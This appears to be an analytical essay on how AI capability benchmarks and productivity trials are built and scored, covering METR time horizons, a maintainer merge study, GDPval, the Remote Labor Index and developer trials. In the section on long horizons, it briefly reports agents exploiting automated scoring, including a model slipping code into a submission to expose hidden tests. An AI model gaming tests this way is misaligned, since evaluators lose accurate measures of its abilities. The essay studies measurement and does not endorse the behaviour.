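Changing the kind of work made a far bigger difference. A January 2026 METR note by one of the paper's main authors summarizes a comparison across domains. Horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use, in which the agent operates programs by looking at the screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter. A model with a two-hour horizon on software would have a horizon of one to three minutes on visual computer use. The note attributes the gap partly to poor perception. Automated scoring therefore can't fully explain the gap, and a suite made up only of coding tasks would have missed it even with perfect human grading.

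Horizons in the other domains also grew exponentially. The note mentions one benchmark where the method doesn't work at all, SWE-Lancer, which consists of paid freelance programming jobs. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Price should be a decent stand-in for hours of work, and according to the note, the reason for the lack of correlation was still unknown.

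### Code that passes its tests

Human review of code is a more direct check on automated scoring, because the task stays the same and only the standard changes. METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, describes a small experiment of this kind on 18 real tasks from two open-source projects, taken from METR's productivity trial with experienced developers. Each task had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human developers' tests, without seeing them, 38 percent of the time, give or take 19 percentage points.

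METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's patches by hand, one per task, including four that had passed the tests. They judged that a maintainer could not have merged any of the 15 without changes. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one had an error in its core logic that the tests had missed.

The reviewers guessed that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a passing patch, about a third of the time these tasks took the original developers, so a patch that can't be merged as is may still be useful. Four patches is also a small sample. If maintainers would accept half of all passing patches, they would still reject four in a row one time in sixteen. Both projects are large and mature, with stricter rules on documentation and testing than most software.

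### The merge study

In March 2026, METR published a much larger study that used SWE-bench Verified, with real maintainers as reviewers instead of its own staff. It recruited four maintainers of projects in the benchmark, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that five models had written in earlier runs by Epoch AI. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and the models' pass rates on those 95 were close to their rates on the full set.

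The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub as they would any other contribution, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They could accept a patch or request changes. METR told them to ignore missing tests, the most common fault found in the August study, because nobody had asked the agents to write any.

For the main result, METR assumed that the maintainers would reject every patch that failed the automated tests. To check this, it had the maintainers review 31 such patches, covering 27 tasks. The tests had rejected a valid patch on only one task, so the assumption looks safe, although METR didn't choose the 31 patches at random.

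Maintainers are not always consistent, and a strict one might reject anyone's work. METR therefore slipped in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged years before, and the maintainers accepted 68 percent of them. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34 percent acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50 percent. The adjusted score compares agents with the people who did the original work, rather than with a perfect acceptance rate.

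Scores from the automated tests were 34.9 points higher than scores from the maintainers before the adjustment and 24.2 points higher after it, with a standard error of 2.7 for the adjusted gap. These figures imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58 percent of tasks, while the maintainers accepted its patch on about 23 percent, or 33 percent after the adjustment. Across the three projects, the gap ranged from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest.

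Some patches were rejected over style or the project's conventions. Others didn't fix the reported problem or broke other code. These are functional failures, which OpenAI's audit of often-failed tasks was not designed to catch. Newer models did better on style, and most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality.

METR also turned the results into time horizons, using the estimates of task length that come with SWE-bench Verified:

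| Model | Horizon by automated tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The right-hand column probably understates the agents' abilities. METR says it fitted these curves to the maintainers' decisions but doesn't mention the 68 percent adjustment. If it didn't make that adjustment, even the human patches would be only 18 points above the 50 percent line. Most SWE-bench tasks are also short and similar in length, so METR had to extend the curves beyond the data.

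The study's biggest limitation is that the agents had no chance to revise. Most human contributors fix complaints about things like naming or layout and resubmit their patch at least once. METR says it isn't claiming that the agents are incapable of passing review, and that better prompts might solve many of the problems. The maintainers may also have recognized some of the human patches, which would raise the 68 percent and make the agents look worse by comparison. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks that projects normally run on new code. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the figures describe agents more than a year old.

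FrontierCode 2.0, a newer benchmark that the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Anthropic announced in November that its Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 49.1 percent, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. Two months earlier, Claude Opus 5 had a score of 97.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified, which only requires changes to pass the tests. The two benchmarks contain different tasks, so the stricter standard may explain only part of that difference. A single FrontierCode score also doesn't distinguish code that doesn't work from working code that a maintainer would send back. But because the best score is near 50 percent, FrontierCode can still show differences between good models, which SWE-bench Verified no longer can.

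### Why there is no 99 percent horizon

Succeeding half the time is useless for a lot of work. The January note estimates that some tasks are worth automating only above a 98 percent success rate, because a failure has serious consequences or is hard to notice. METR also reports 80 percent horizons, and the formula can produce a horizon for any other success rate. METR estimates Claude Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon at about 12 hours and its 80 percent horizon at about 1 hour and 10 minutes. Extending the same curve to 99 percent gives a horizon of about 19 seconds.

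METR doesn't publish such figures, for good reason. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't follow the data closely at both ends. In one check, METR counted Claude Opus 4.6 as succeeding on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80 percent horizon almost doubled. A few failures on very easy tasks had been flattening the curve, and without them it dropped more steeply and crossed 50 percent sooner.

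Measuring a 99 percent horizon properly would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, according to the January note, but the whole suite has only 228. The figure of 300 is statistically reasonable because an agent with a true success rate of 99 percent has about a 5 percent chance of completing that many tasks without a failure, so a perfect record would be fair evidence of a higher rate. The tasks would have to be varied because an agent that is reliable on familiar work may fail on a rare kind of task that the suite omits.

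Broken tasks are another obstacle. If 2 percent of the tasks reject correct answers, no agent can score above 98 percent without cheating, and METR would have to report a 99 percent horizon of zero for every model. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and found that far more than 2 percent of its tasks were flawed.

### Horizons above 16 hours

METR has too few long tasks to measure the best models reliably. To estimate the task length at which a model's success rate falls to one half, it needs tasks that the model usually fails. None of its tasks takes longer than 30 hours and few are close to that length, so the best models' results depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve relating success rate to task length. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated. In May 2026, when METR added a result for Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements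 above 16 hours were unreliable.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours around the 12-hour time horizon estimated for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the estimate literally, partly because the lengths of many long tasks were estimated, not measured. When METR compared such estimates with real human times, 80 percent were within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 16 hours could well take 4. The tasks with the longest listed times are also the most likely to be overestimated, which raises the best models' measured horizons.

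A few tasks can change a model's time horizon substantially. When METR dropped the 34 tasks whose details are public, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes, almost entirely because the dropped tasks included five machine-learning tasks that the model was very good at. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them.

Agents can also exploit automated scoring. METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted attempts at cheating, which included slipping code into a submission to expose the hidden tests.

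### Whether the trend is sound

Critics argue that the headline number is misleading, and METR agrees with much of the criticism. The January note lists more weaknesses than most critics do. It gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, and its author says they have no idea whether the true value is nearer 3.5 or 6.5 hours. *How to game the METR plot* questions the logistic curve and how people read the chart, but it objects more to the misreadings than to the idea of a horizon.

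METR argues in its defence that the rate of growth matters more than any single horizon and is much easier to measure. If METR had overestimated every task's length by 50%, every model's horizon would also be 50% too long, but the doubling time would stay the same. The longest tasks are also roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest, so even fairly large errors barely change the measured growth rate.

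An outside reanalysis, ErnestScribbler's (2026) *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, supports this. It allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version. An untested possibility is that METR used stronger people for the harder tasks, which would create an error that grows with task length and so changes the slope. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of the January note's author, had raised a related worry because most of the longer tasks have no human times.

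Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem with the scale itself. Tasks that take humans longer are generally harder for AI models, but difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon tenfold, from 3 minutes to 30, while another tenfold increase, to 5 hours, takes a much larger one. This undermines comparisons between early and recent doublings. The flat range didn't make the recent doublings easier, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had a horizon of about an hour, above that range, in early 2025.

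This trend covers only tasks that a program can score, and the evidence is mixed on whether agents are improving as fast on other tasks. The messier tasks and the other domains showed similar growth. In the merge study, the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated ones, but METR calls this weak evidence. The difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR kept only the models that were the best of their time. METR has shown convincingly that automated scores are too high as a measure of usable code, but not whether the gap between them and the maintainers' scores is growing or shrinking.

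Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is large and growing. At an 80 percent success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. These extrapolations aren't METR measurements. Part of the difference may come from how each company defines a task, but a factor of 33 is hard to explain by definitions alone.

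### The November 2026 update

METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to its tests, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing coverage in The Information, reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

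The original trend underestimated progress on the tasks it covers. The 2025 paper extrapolated a doubling every six or seven months and projected a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. Starting from 40 hours and doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would reach 167 hours in about seven months. Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026, made in January, was 24 hours. The old and new horizons are hard to compare exactly because the tasks changed, but that change is unlikely to account for a difference this large.

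Adding longer tasks fixes the problem at 16 hours, but most work that takes people more than 16 hours isn't fully self-contained, as a commenter points out in *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*. A programmer can spend twenty minutes on a bug without talking to anybody, but hardly anyone works for a month without asking a question or finding out that the plan has changed. A suite of self-contained tasks therefore probably represents a smaller share of month-long work than of twenty-minute work.

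The update also tests judgement directly. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers graded them. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, but also that grades rose from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. Those two statements are somewhat hard to reconcile, though the second suggests real progress. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

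Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI got a similar result when it tried six models on real tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two at the top of its index of benchmark results, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Neither experiment has yet produced comparable scores over a long enough period to establish a trend, and Matt Putz, who worked on METR's update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

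## GDPval and the Remote Labor Index: two samples of paid work

Benchmark builders can avoid the limits of automated scoring by paying people to judge whether a model's work is at least as good as a human professional's. GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, does this for tasks, mostly research and writing, from 44 occupations. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI introduced a month later, does it for freelance projects, mostly design, video and other visual work. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched or beat the professional on 84.9 percent of GDPval tasks and 6.25 percent of Remote Labor Index projects.

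Both figures are included scores, and the two benchmarks include very different work. The figures contradict each other only if they are read as estimates of how much paid computer work AI can do.

### How OpenAI chose the tasks

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP) and looked in each for the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. To decide which occupations were mostly digital, they had GPT-4o classify the tasks listed for each one in O*NET, a US government database of what jobs involve. An occupation qualified if at least 60 percent of its tasks were digital, with more weight given to important and frequent tasks. They ended up with 44 occupations that together earn about $3 trillion a year.

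Under the 60 percent rule, a job that is 55 percent digital contributes nothing to GDPval, not even its digital tasks. From jobs that are at least 60 percent digital, GDPval includes only tasks that people can do on a computer, which leaves out the physical work. The occupations listed in OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) include registered nurses, concierges and police supervisors. A nursing task in GDPval can involve writing a care plan, but not looking after the patient.

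Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in total, based on their own work. Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and a deliverable produced by a human expert. The paper's scores come from a "gold" subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation. Leaving out the other 1,100 probably didn't raise the models' scores, since experts rated the gold tasks slightly harder on average (3.32 out of 5, compared with 3.20 for the full set). Because every occupation has the same number of tasks, a concierge's work counts as much as a software developer's, and the score isn't weighted by economic value, despite the benchmark's name.

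The prompt supplies the full context, and the model gets one attempt, with no chance to ask a question or respond to feedback. Patwardhan and colleagues also put four kinds of digital work out of scope:

- tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge, the know-how that people rarely write down
- tasks that need personally identifiable information
- tasks that use proprietary software
- tasks that involve communication between people

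Tasks excluded for privacy aren't necessarily harder than the ones included, but tasks that depend on tacit knowledge or communication can be, because a model that lacks the knowledge and can't ask anyone for it has to guess. OpenAI gives the example of a lawyer who has to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right approach. A GDPval task starts after that decision, with a request for the brief.

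### Cutting the context

An appendix to the paper tests one of these exclusions. The researchers shortened the prompts to an average of 42 percent of their original length by removing details such as where to find data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 then did worse against the human experts, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The paper shows the drop in a chart but doesn't give its size in the text. The experiment used an earlier version of the gold subset, so its win rates aren't comparable with the main results.

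GPT-5 scored lower with the shortened prompt than with the full context, as a sceptic would expect, but the drop is hard to interpret. The paper mentions collecting new work only from GPT-5, so the graders presumably compared that work with the original deliverables, whose creators knew exactly what the task required. A human expert given the shortened prompt would probably have done worse too, and part of the drop may reflect formatting preferences that nobody could have guessed.

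In other ways the test was easier than real work, because the data was still somewhere in the reference files and wasn't mixed in with thousands of irrelevant documents. GPT-5 is also more than a year old. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the newer model as better at filling routine gaps from context and at asking questions when the answer matters, though a single-attempt benchmark gives no credit for a good question.

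### From 550 freelance projects to 240

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, bought finished work instead of commissioning new tasks. They started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, and removed those that didn't suit a standardized test. They excluded work that required physical labour, teamwork or interaction with the client. They also excluded work that evaluators couldn't judge immediately, such as search engine optimization, where it can take months to see whether a website rises in the rankings, and work that evaluators couldn't view on a web-based platform, such as desktop applications. This left 43 categories according to the main text, or 45 according to the appendix.

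The researchers then bought 550 past projects from 358 experienced freelancers, for an average of $41 each. They removed projects that were incomplete, needed human interaction or came in formats that the evaluation platform couldn't display. The final set has 240 projects. The paper lists 207 from the main round of buying, 7 from an extra round aimed at the long tail, and 33 that the team found online and got permission to use. These add up to 247, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. By that count, a little under 40 percent of the original 550 made the final set.

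The remaining projects cover 23 of the 64 categories. On average, they took professionals 28.9 hours and cost $633. One project was to make five animations of a pair of earbuds, with 3D models, based on a few photographs. Another was to design a new bathroom from a scanned floor plan. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) attributes the index's visual slant to a rule, meant to make grading possible, that evaluators must be able to judge the output by looking at it.

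### Scores since October 2025

Manus, the best agent at launch, completed 6 of the 240 projects (2.5 percent) to a standard that a client would accept. These were mostly cheaper projects, worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, so weighting by price would cut its score to 1.2 percent.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the best score by mid-2026, 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. It completed about 38 projects, compared with 20 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15 for GPT-5.5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports 16.1 percent for Claude Fable 5, but Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard also listed 15.8 percent as of 23 July.

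Better models account for only part of this improvement, because the test conditions also changed. The first agents had a default limit of one hour and a budget of $30 per project. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that critiqued each draft until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 for most models and $150 for Claude Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. The newer scores therefore better reflect what the models can do, but the sixfold increase is an unreliable measure of how much they improved. The comparison between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 is more reliable because both ran in the newer setup, where the score nearly doubled.

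GPT-5.5 is the best model for comparing the two benchmarks because it has an official score on both:

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Video, graphics, 3D models, audio |
| Average time for a human | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | 71% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.25% |

The GDPval score for GPT-5.5 comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026). The GPT-5.2 row is less exact because that model ran at a different level of reasoning effort on each benchmark. Even so, compared with GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 roughly halved the share of losses on GDPval and more than doubled the share of successes on the index.

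Newer models would probably score higher on both benchmarks. The launch tables for GPT-6 Astra have no GDPval score, but they show it scoring 95.9 percent on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, compared with 83.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Computer-aided design is one of the largest categories in the Remote Labor Index. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 score about the same on its machine-graded version of GDPval. But Brand and Burnham note that this version compares models only with each other, so it can't show how often either matches a human.

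### Different tasks or different graders?

Differences in scoring rules are unlikely to explain the 79-point gap. On both benchmarks, a person compares the model's deliverable with a professional's, and a tie counts as a success. Counting ties makes a large difference on GDPval, where GPT-5.2 won 50 percent of its comparisons and tied another 21 percent. Epoch AI's GDPval page shows only the wins by default, but both GPT-5.5 scores include ties.

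GDPval is stricter than the Remote Labor Index in one respect. GDPval's graders rank two deliverables, so a usable report can lose to a slightly better one. If a fifth of comparisons were ties, a second human expert as good as the first would win or tie only 60 percent of the time. Evaluators for the index decide whether a reasonable client would accept the work, and they forgive minor flaws that the human version shares.

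Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the human's. About 29 percent of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and roughly half were acceptable but worse than the human's. In the other 23 percent, the new expert preferred GPT-5's version. GPT-5 would therefore have scored higher on GDPval if graders had been asked whether a client would accept the work.

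Other differences in grading may lower scores on the index. Its evaluators know which deliverable is the model's, and GDPval's graders don't. GDPval's graders could sometimes guess, though, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Mazeika and colleagues also rechecked every AI success in the original study, which could only reduce the count. They rechecked 50 other comparisons and found no good work that the evaluators had wrongly rejected, but with a sample that small, the true error rate could still be as high as 5.8 percent. GPT-5.5 passed 15 projects and failed 225. If 5.8 percent of those 225 were wrongly rejected, it should have passed 13 more, which would nearly double its score but leave it below 12 percent.

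The most direct way to separate the two effects would be to have each team's graders score the other benchmark's deliverables. Neither team reports doing this. The closest substitute is an experiment with an automated judge.

### The automated judge

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI agent to replace it. The agent opens both deliverables in the relevant applications, inspects them and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The team adjusted a single threshold until the judge's acceptance rate for four earlier models was close to the human evaluators' 3.3 percent. It then ran the judge on two newer models:

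| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge accepted about 43 of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 15. GPT-5.5's bathroom design shows how this can happen. The picture of the finished room looked good, but GPT-5.5 had made it with an image generator, and the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed and untextured. To catch this, a judge has to examine the file in 3D software, and operating such software is one of the things current agents do worst. Earlier models often failed in obvious ways, so calibrating the judge on their work gave little warning that it would accept work that only looked good.

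On the same tasks, this judge scored GPT-5.5 just under 12 points higher than the human evaluators did. If the human evaluators had been as lenient, the gap between the two benchmarks would still have been 67 points. This is good evidence that most of the gap comes from the tasks, although it doesn't show how GDPval's graders would have scored the projects.

The Remote Labor Index's automated judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, so it can help track relative progress. GDPval's automated grader agrees with human experts 66 percent of the time, while the experts agree with each other 71 percent of the time. The gap may be wider on other models, since the index's judge also looked accurate on the models used to calibrate it.

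Among the differences between the tasks, the kind of output explains the gap in results better than length does. The index's projects take people about four times as long as GDPval's tasks. However, models' win rates fall as tasks get longer on GDPval but not on the index, which is also why time horizons don't fit the index's data. The few successes in the index's original study were mostly in audio, images, report writing, data retrieval and code for interactive charts, and some of that work is close to what GDPval contains.

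Freelancers and agents also use different tools. Freelancers use programs such as Photoshop, which doesn't run on the agents' Linux desktop, so the agents must use free alternatives. Some of a task's apparent difficulty may therefore come from missing software. GDPval avoids this problem by excluding work that needs proprietary software.

Practice on the published tasks may also have raised GDPval scores. OpenAI published the prompts and reference files for all 220 gold tasks, whereas 230 of the index's 240 projects are private. Brand and Burnham also found that about 5 percent of GDPval tasks assume a date that has now passed, such as a request for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025. These tasks have become easier because a model with web access can now look up what happened, but this can't have added more than about 5 points.

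### Is the excluded work harder?

According to their appendix, Mazeika and colleagues left content writing and related categories out of the Remote Labor Index because AI could already do many of the projects, so including them would have provided little information. This is evidence against the claim, often made by people who quote the index's low scores, that the excluded categories must be harder still. Mazeika and colleagues say, correctly, that an AI with a perfect score might still do worse than humans on the work they didn't evaluate.

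This is reasonable for a benchmark meant to track progress, but a problem when people use the benchmark to estimate how much remote work AI can do. According to the original paper, its results show that most economically valuable remote work is far beyond current agents. The United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* says that agents "fail at 97% of real remote work tasks". Neither statement accounts for the writing work that the index excluded because AI was good at it.

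If writing tasks were added to the Remote Labor Index and made up a tenth of it, and GPT-5.5 succeeded on 60 percent of them, its overall score would rise from 6.25 to about 11.6 percent. The 60 percent figure is invented, but it is well below the model's score on GDPval, where writing is a large part of the work.

Customer service also fits poorly with the idea that the excluded work is harder. The Remote Labor Index excludes it because it requires direct contact with clients, yet companies already use AI agents to deal with customers. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98.0 percent on Tau2-bench Telecom, a test of complex customer-service workflows. Another model simulates the customer in that test, so the score doesn't measure how many real customers would get their problems solved. It does show that interaction alone doesn't make a task too hard for GPT-5.5, which completes only 6.25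 percent of the index's projects. GDPval includes customer service representatives but excludes communication between people, so a typical task for that occupation is to write one good reply to an enquiry.

Some of the excluded work is surely harder for AI. An AI agent can't take photographs at a client's wedding, and managing a project over several months involves many of the things that both benchmarks avoid. For most excluded categories, nobody knows whether the work is harder. The Remote Labor Index ruled out 18 categories by name. Roughly 20 more, including bookkeeping and civil engineering, were eligible but have no project in the final set, probably more because of which freelancers sold usable files than because of what AI can do.

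The overall rate is therefore very uncertain. The index covers 23 of 64 categories, or 36 percent, which is only a crude estimate of the share of work it covers because categories differ in size. With that estimate, Claude Fable 5's rate of 15.8 percent on the index implies a rate for all the work on Upwork between about 6 percent, if it would fail everything in the excluded categories, and about 70 percent, if it would complete everything in them.

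### Looking for the context in 2,000 files

GDPval's reduced-context experiment removed information from the prompt. In AA-Briefcase, a benchmark that the company Artificial Analysis launched in June 2026, the information a model needs is mixed in with other files. The benchmark's 91 tasks belong to four projects in fields such as data science and corporate strategy, and each project simulates several weeks of office work. The model has to search company documents, meeting transcripts, more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages, some of which contradict each other, and then produce something like a financial model or a board presentation.

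Each task has a list of pass-or-fail checks, such as whether the model used the right evidence and met requirements that appear only in the files. According to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026), Claude Fable 5 had the highest pass rate of any model but passed every check on only 3 percent of the 91 tasks. On 31 tasks, no model passed more than half of the checks.

Meeting every criterion is a strict standard. A model with an independent 80 percent chance of passing each of 15 checks would pass them all less than 4 percent of the time. The launch article gives no score for human professionals, who might also miss a requirement buried in an old email. The 3 percent therefore isn't comparable with the 84.9 percent on GDPval, where a deliverable with several mistakes can still be judged better than the human version.

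The results by number of files are more useful for judging what GDPval leaves out. The stronger models passed about 55 percent of the checks that needed only the prompt and about 40 percent of those that needed five or more files. Having to find the context may therefore lower the pass rate by around 15 points, or somewhat less if the checks that need many files are also harder for other reasons. Scattered information explains only part of the low scores, because these models also failed about 45 percent of the checks that needed only the prompt.

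These figures are from June. On 3 December, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was first on the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, and Claude Fable 5.2 was among the leaders. The leaderboard ranks models by Elo, a relative rating that here combines the checks with head-to-head comparisons, so it doesn't show how many tasks the newer models complete without a mistake.

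## A productivity trial that lost the tasks AI helps with most

In METR's second trial of whether AI speeds up programmers, many participants held back tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Those were probably the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time, so their absence probably made AI look less useful than it was. Readers of a benchmark usually have the opposite worry, that the excluded tasks would have lowered the score.

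### The first trial

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues asked 16 programmers to list real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The programmers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for that task. They recorded their own time, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

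The order of these steps matters. Some earlier studies counted lines of code or completed changes, and AI can raise those counts by writing wordier code or splitting one change into several. Here the task was fixed before anyone knew whether AI would be allowed. The trial measured the change in time:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI disallowed) − 1

After adjusting for the forecasts, Becker and colleagues found that, across 246 tasks, the programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent.

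The trial was small and tested early-2025 tools on large, mature projects. An outside reanalysis, *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, allowed for the effect to vary between trials, as it does in medicine and economics, and estimated only a 66 to 79 percent probability that AI slowed developers down on average.

### The second trial

METR (2026) reported in February on a second trial, which it had started in August 2025 to see what newer tools had changed. Ten of the original developers returned, and 47 new ones joined from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and less mature. Together they worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. As in the first trial, developers submitted each task before random assignment decided whether they could use AI on it. The pay was now $50 an hour.

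| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Taken at face value, both new estimates suggest that AI had gone from slowing developers down to modestly speeding them up, though both intervals include zero. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than it had before, but it bases this mainly on conversations with them. It considers the trial's own data very weak evidence of how much had changed, because of what the developers said about the tasks they hadn't submitted.

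### How the tasks went missing

Suppose a developer has two tasks to do. The first takes two hours with or without AI, so submitting it to the trial adds no work, whether or not AI is allowed. The second takes two hours with AI and 20 without, so submitting it means a 50 percent chance of 18 extra hours of work. The developer submits the first task and does the second with AI, outside the trial. METR then correctly measures no time saved on the first task but has no record of the second.

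One participant admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand, saying, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed." When METR surveyed the developers, between 30 and 50 percent said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The share of tasks they held back is unknown, but METR believes it was a minority.

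Random assignment can't correct for the withheld tasks, because it makes the AI and no-AI groups comparable only for tasks that developers submitted. The withheld tasks are missing not at random, since developers held them back because of the benefit they expected from AI, which is what METR was trying to measure.

A growing share of developers also told METR that they wouldn't want to do half of their work without AI, and some declined to take part. One of the original participants wrote, "I'm torn," because they wanted to help but liked AI too much to give it up. METR therefore probably has too little data on the most active users of AI, who may be the people it most wants to know about.

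Some developers submitted a task, were told to do it without AI, and never finished it. One finished none of their no-AI tasks. Unlike withholding a task, this happens after random assignment, so it can make the two groups of tasks unequal. Suppose AI halves the time on every task, and a developer has ten tasks in each group and expects them all to take equally long. Without AI, five tasks in each group would take one hour and five would take five hours, for an average of three hours. With AI, the average is an hour and a half. If the developer gives up on three of the long no-AI tasks, the seven finished ones average about 2.1 hours, and AI appears to save 30 percent instead of 50. Adjusting for forecasts can't correct this, because the developer didn't know in advance which tasks would be long. METR judged unfinished tasks to be a less serious problem than withheld ones.

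Withholding tasks biases the measured speed-up downwards only if developers can tell which tasks AI will help with. The first trial gives reason to doubt that they can, since its participants were wrong even about whether AI was helping. If developers were only guessing, the withheld tasks would be much like the submitted ones, and leaving them out would hardly change the average.

### Lower pay and parallel agents

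The pay cut makes it harder to say why developers became so selective. Doing a 20-hour task by hand would have earned a developer $3,000 at the first trial's rate but $1,000 at the second's. METR thinks the main reason was that developers expected more from AI, but that the lower pay contributed, so their reluctance to work without AI is not a clean measure of how much AI had improved. The pay cut also complicates the comparison with the first trial, because the ten developers who came back for a third of the pay may differ from the six who didn't.

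By late 2025, many developers were also letting an AI agent work on one task while they worked on another. Suppose a task would take 45 minutes by hand. With an agent, the developer spends ten minutes giving instructions, does something else for 40 minutes while the agent runs, and spends ten minutes checking the result. AI has cut the developer's working time on the task by 56 percent, to 20 minutes, but lengthened the time from start to finish by 33 percent, to an hour. Some participants told METR that this made it difficult to report their time. Some also said that the quality of their work, or how many tests and how much documentation they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI, which a comparison of times doesn't measure.

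### How far could the missing tasks move the average?

Suppose developers in the second trial withheld a third of their tasks, and AI would have halved the time on them. On the submitted two thirds, AI changed the time by −4 percent, the estimate for the new developers. If all tasks take equally long by hand, the average change is:

2/3 × (−4%) + 1/3 × (−50%) = −19%

So a trial could report a saving of 4 percent when the true figure is 19 percent, even if it measured the submitted tasks correctly. The difference grows if the withheld tasks are longer, which is likely, because people have more reason to avoid doing a long task by hand. If each withheld task would take six hours by hand and each submitted one two hours, the withheld third makes up 60 percent of the hours, and AI reduces the total time by about 32 percent.

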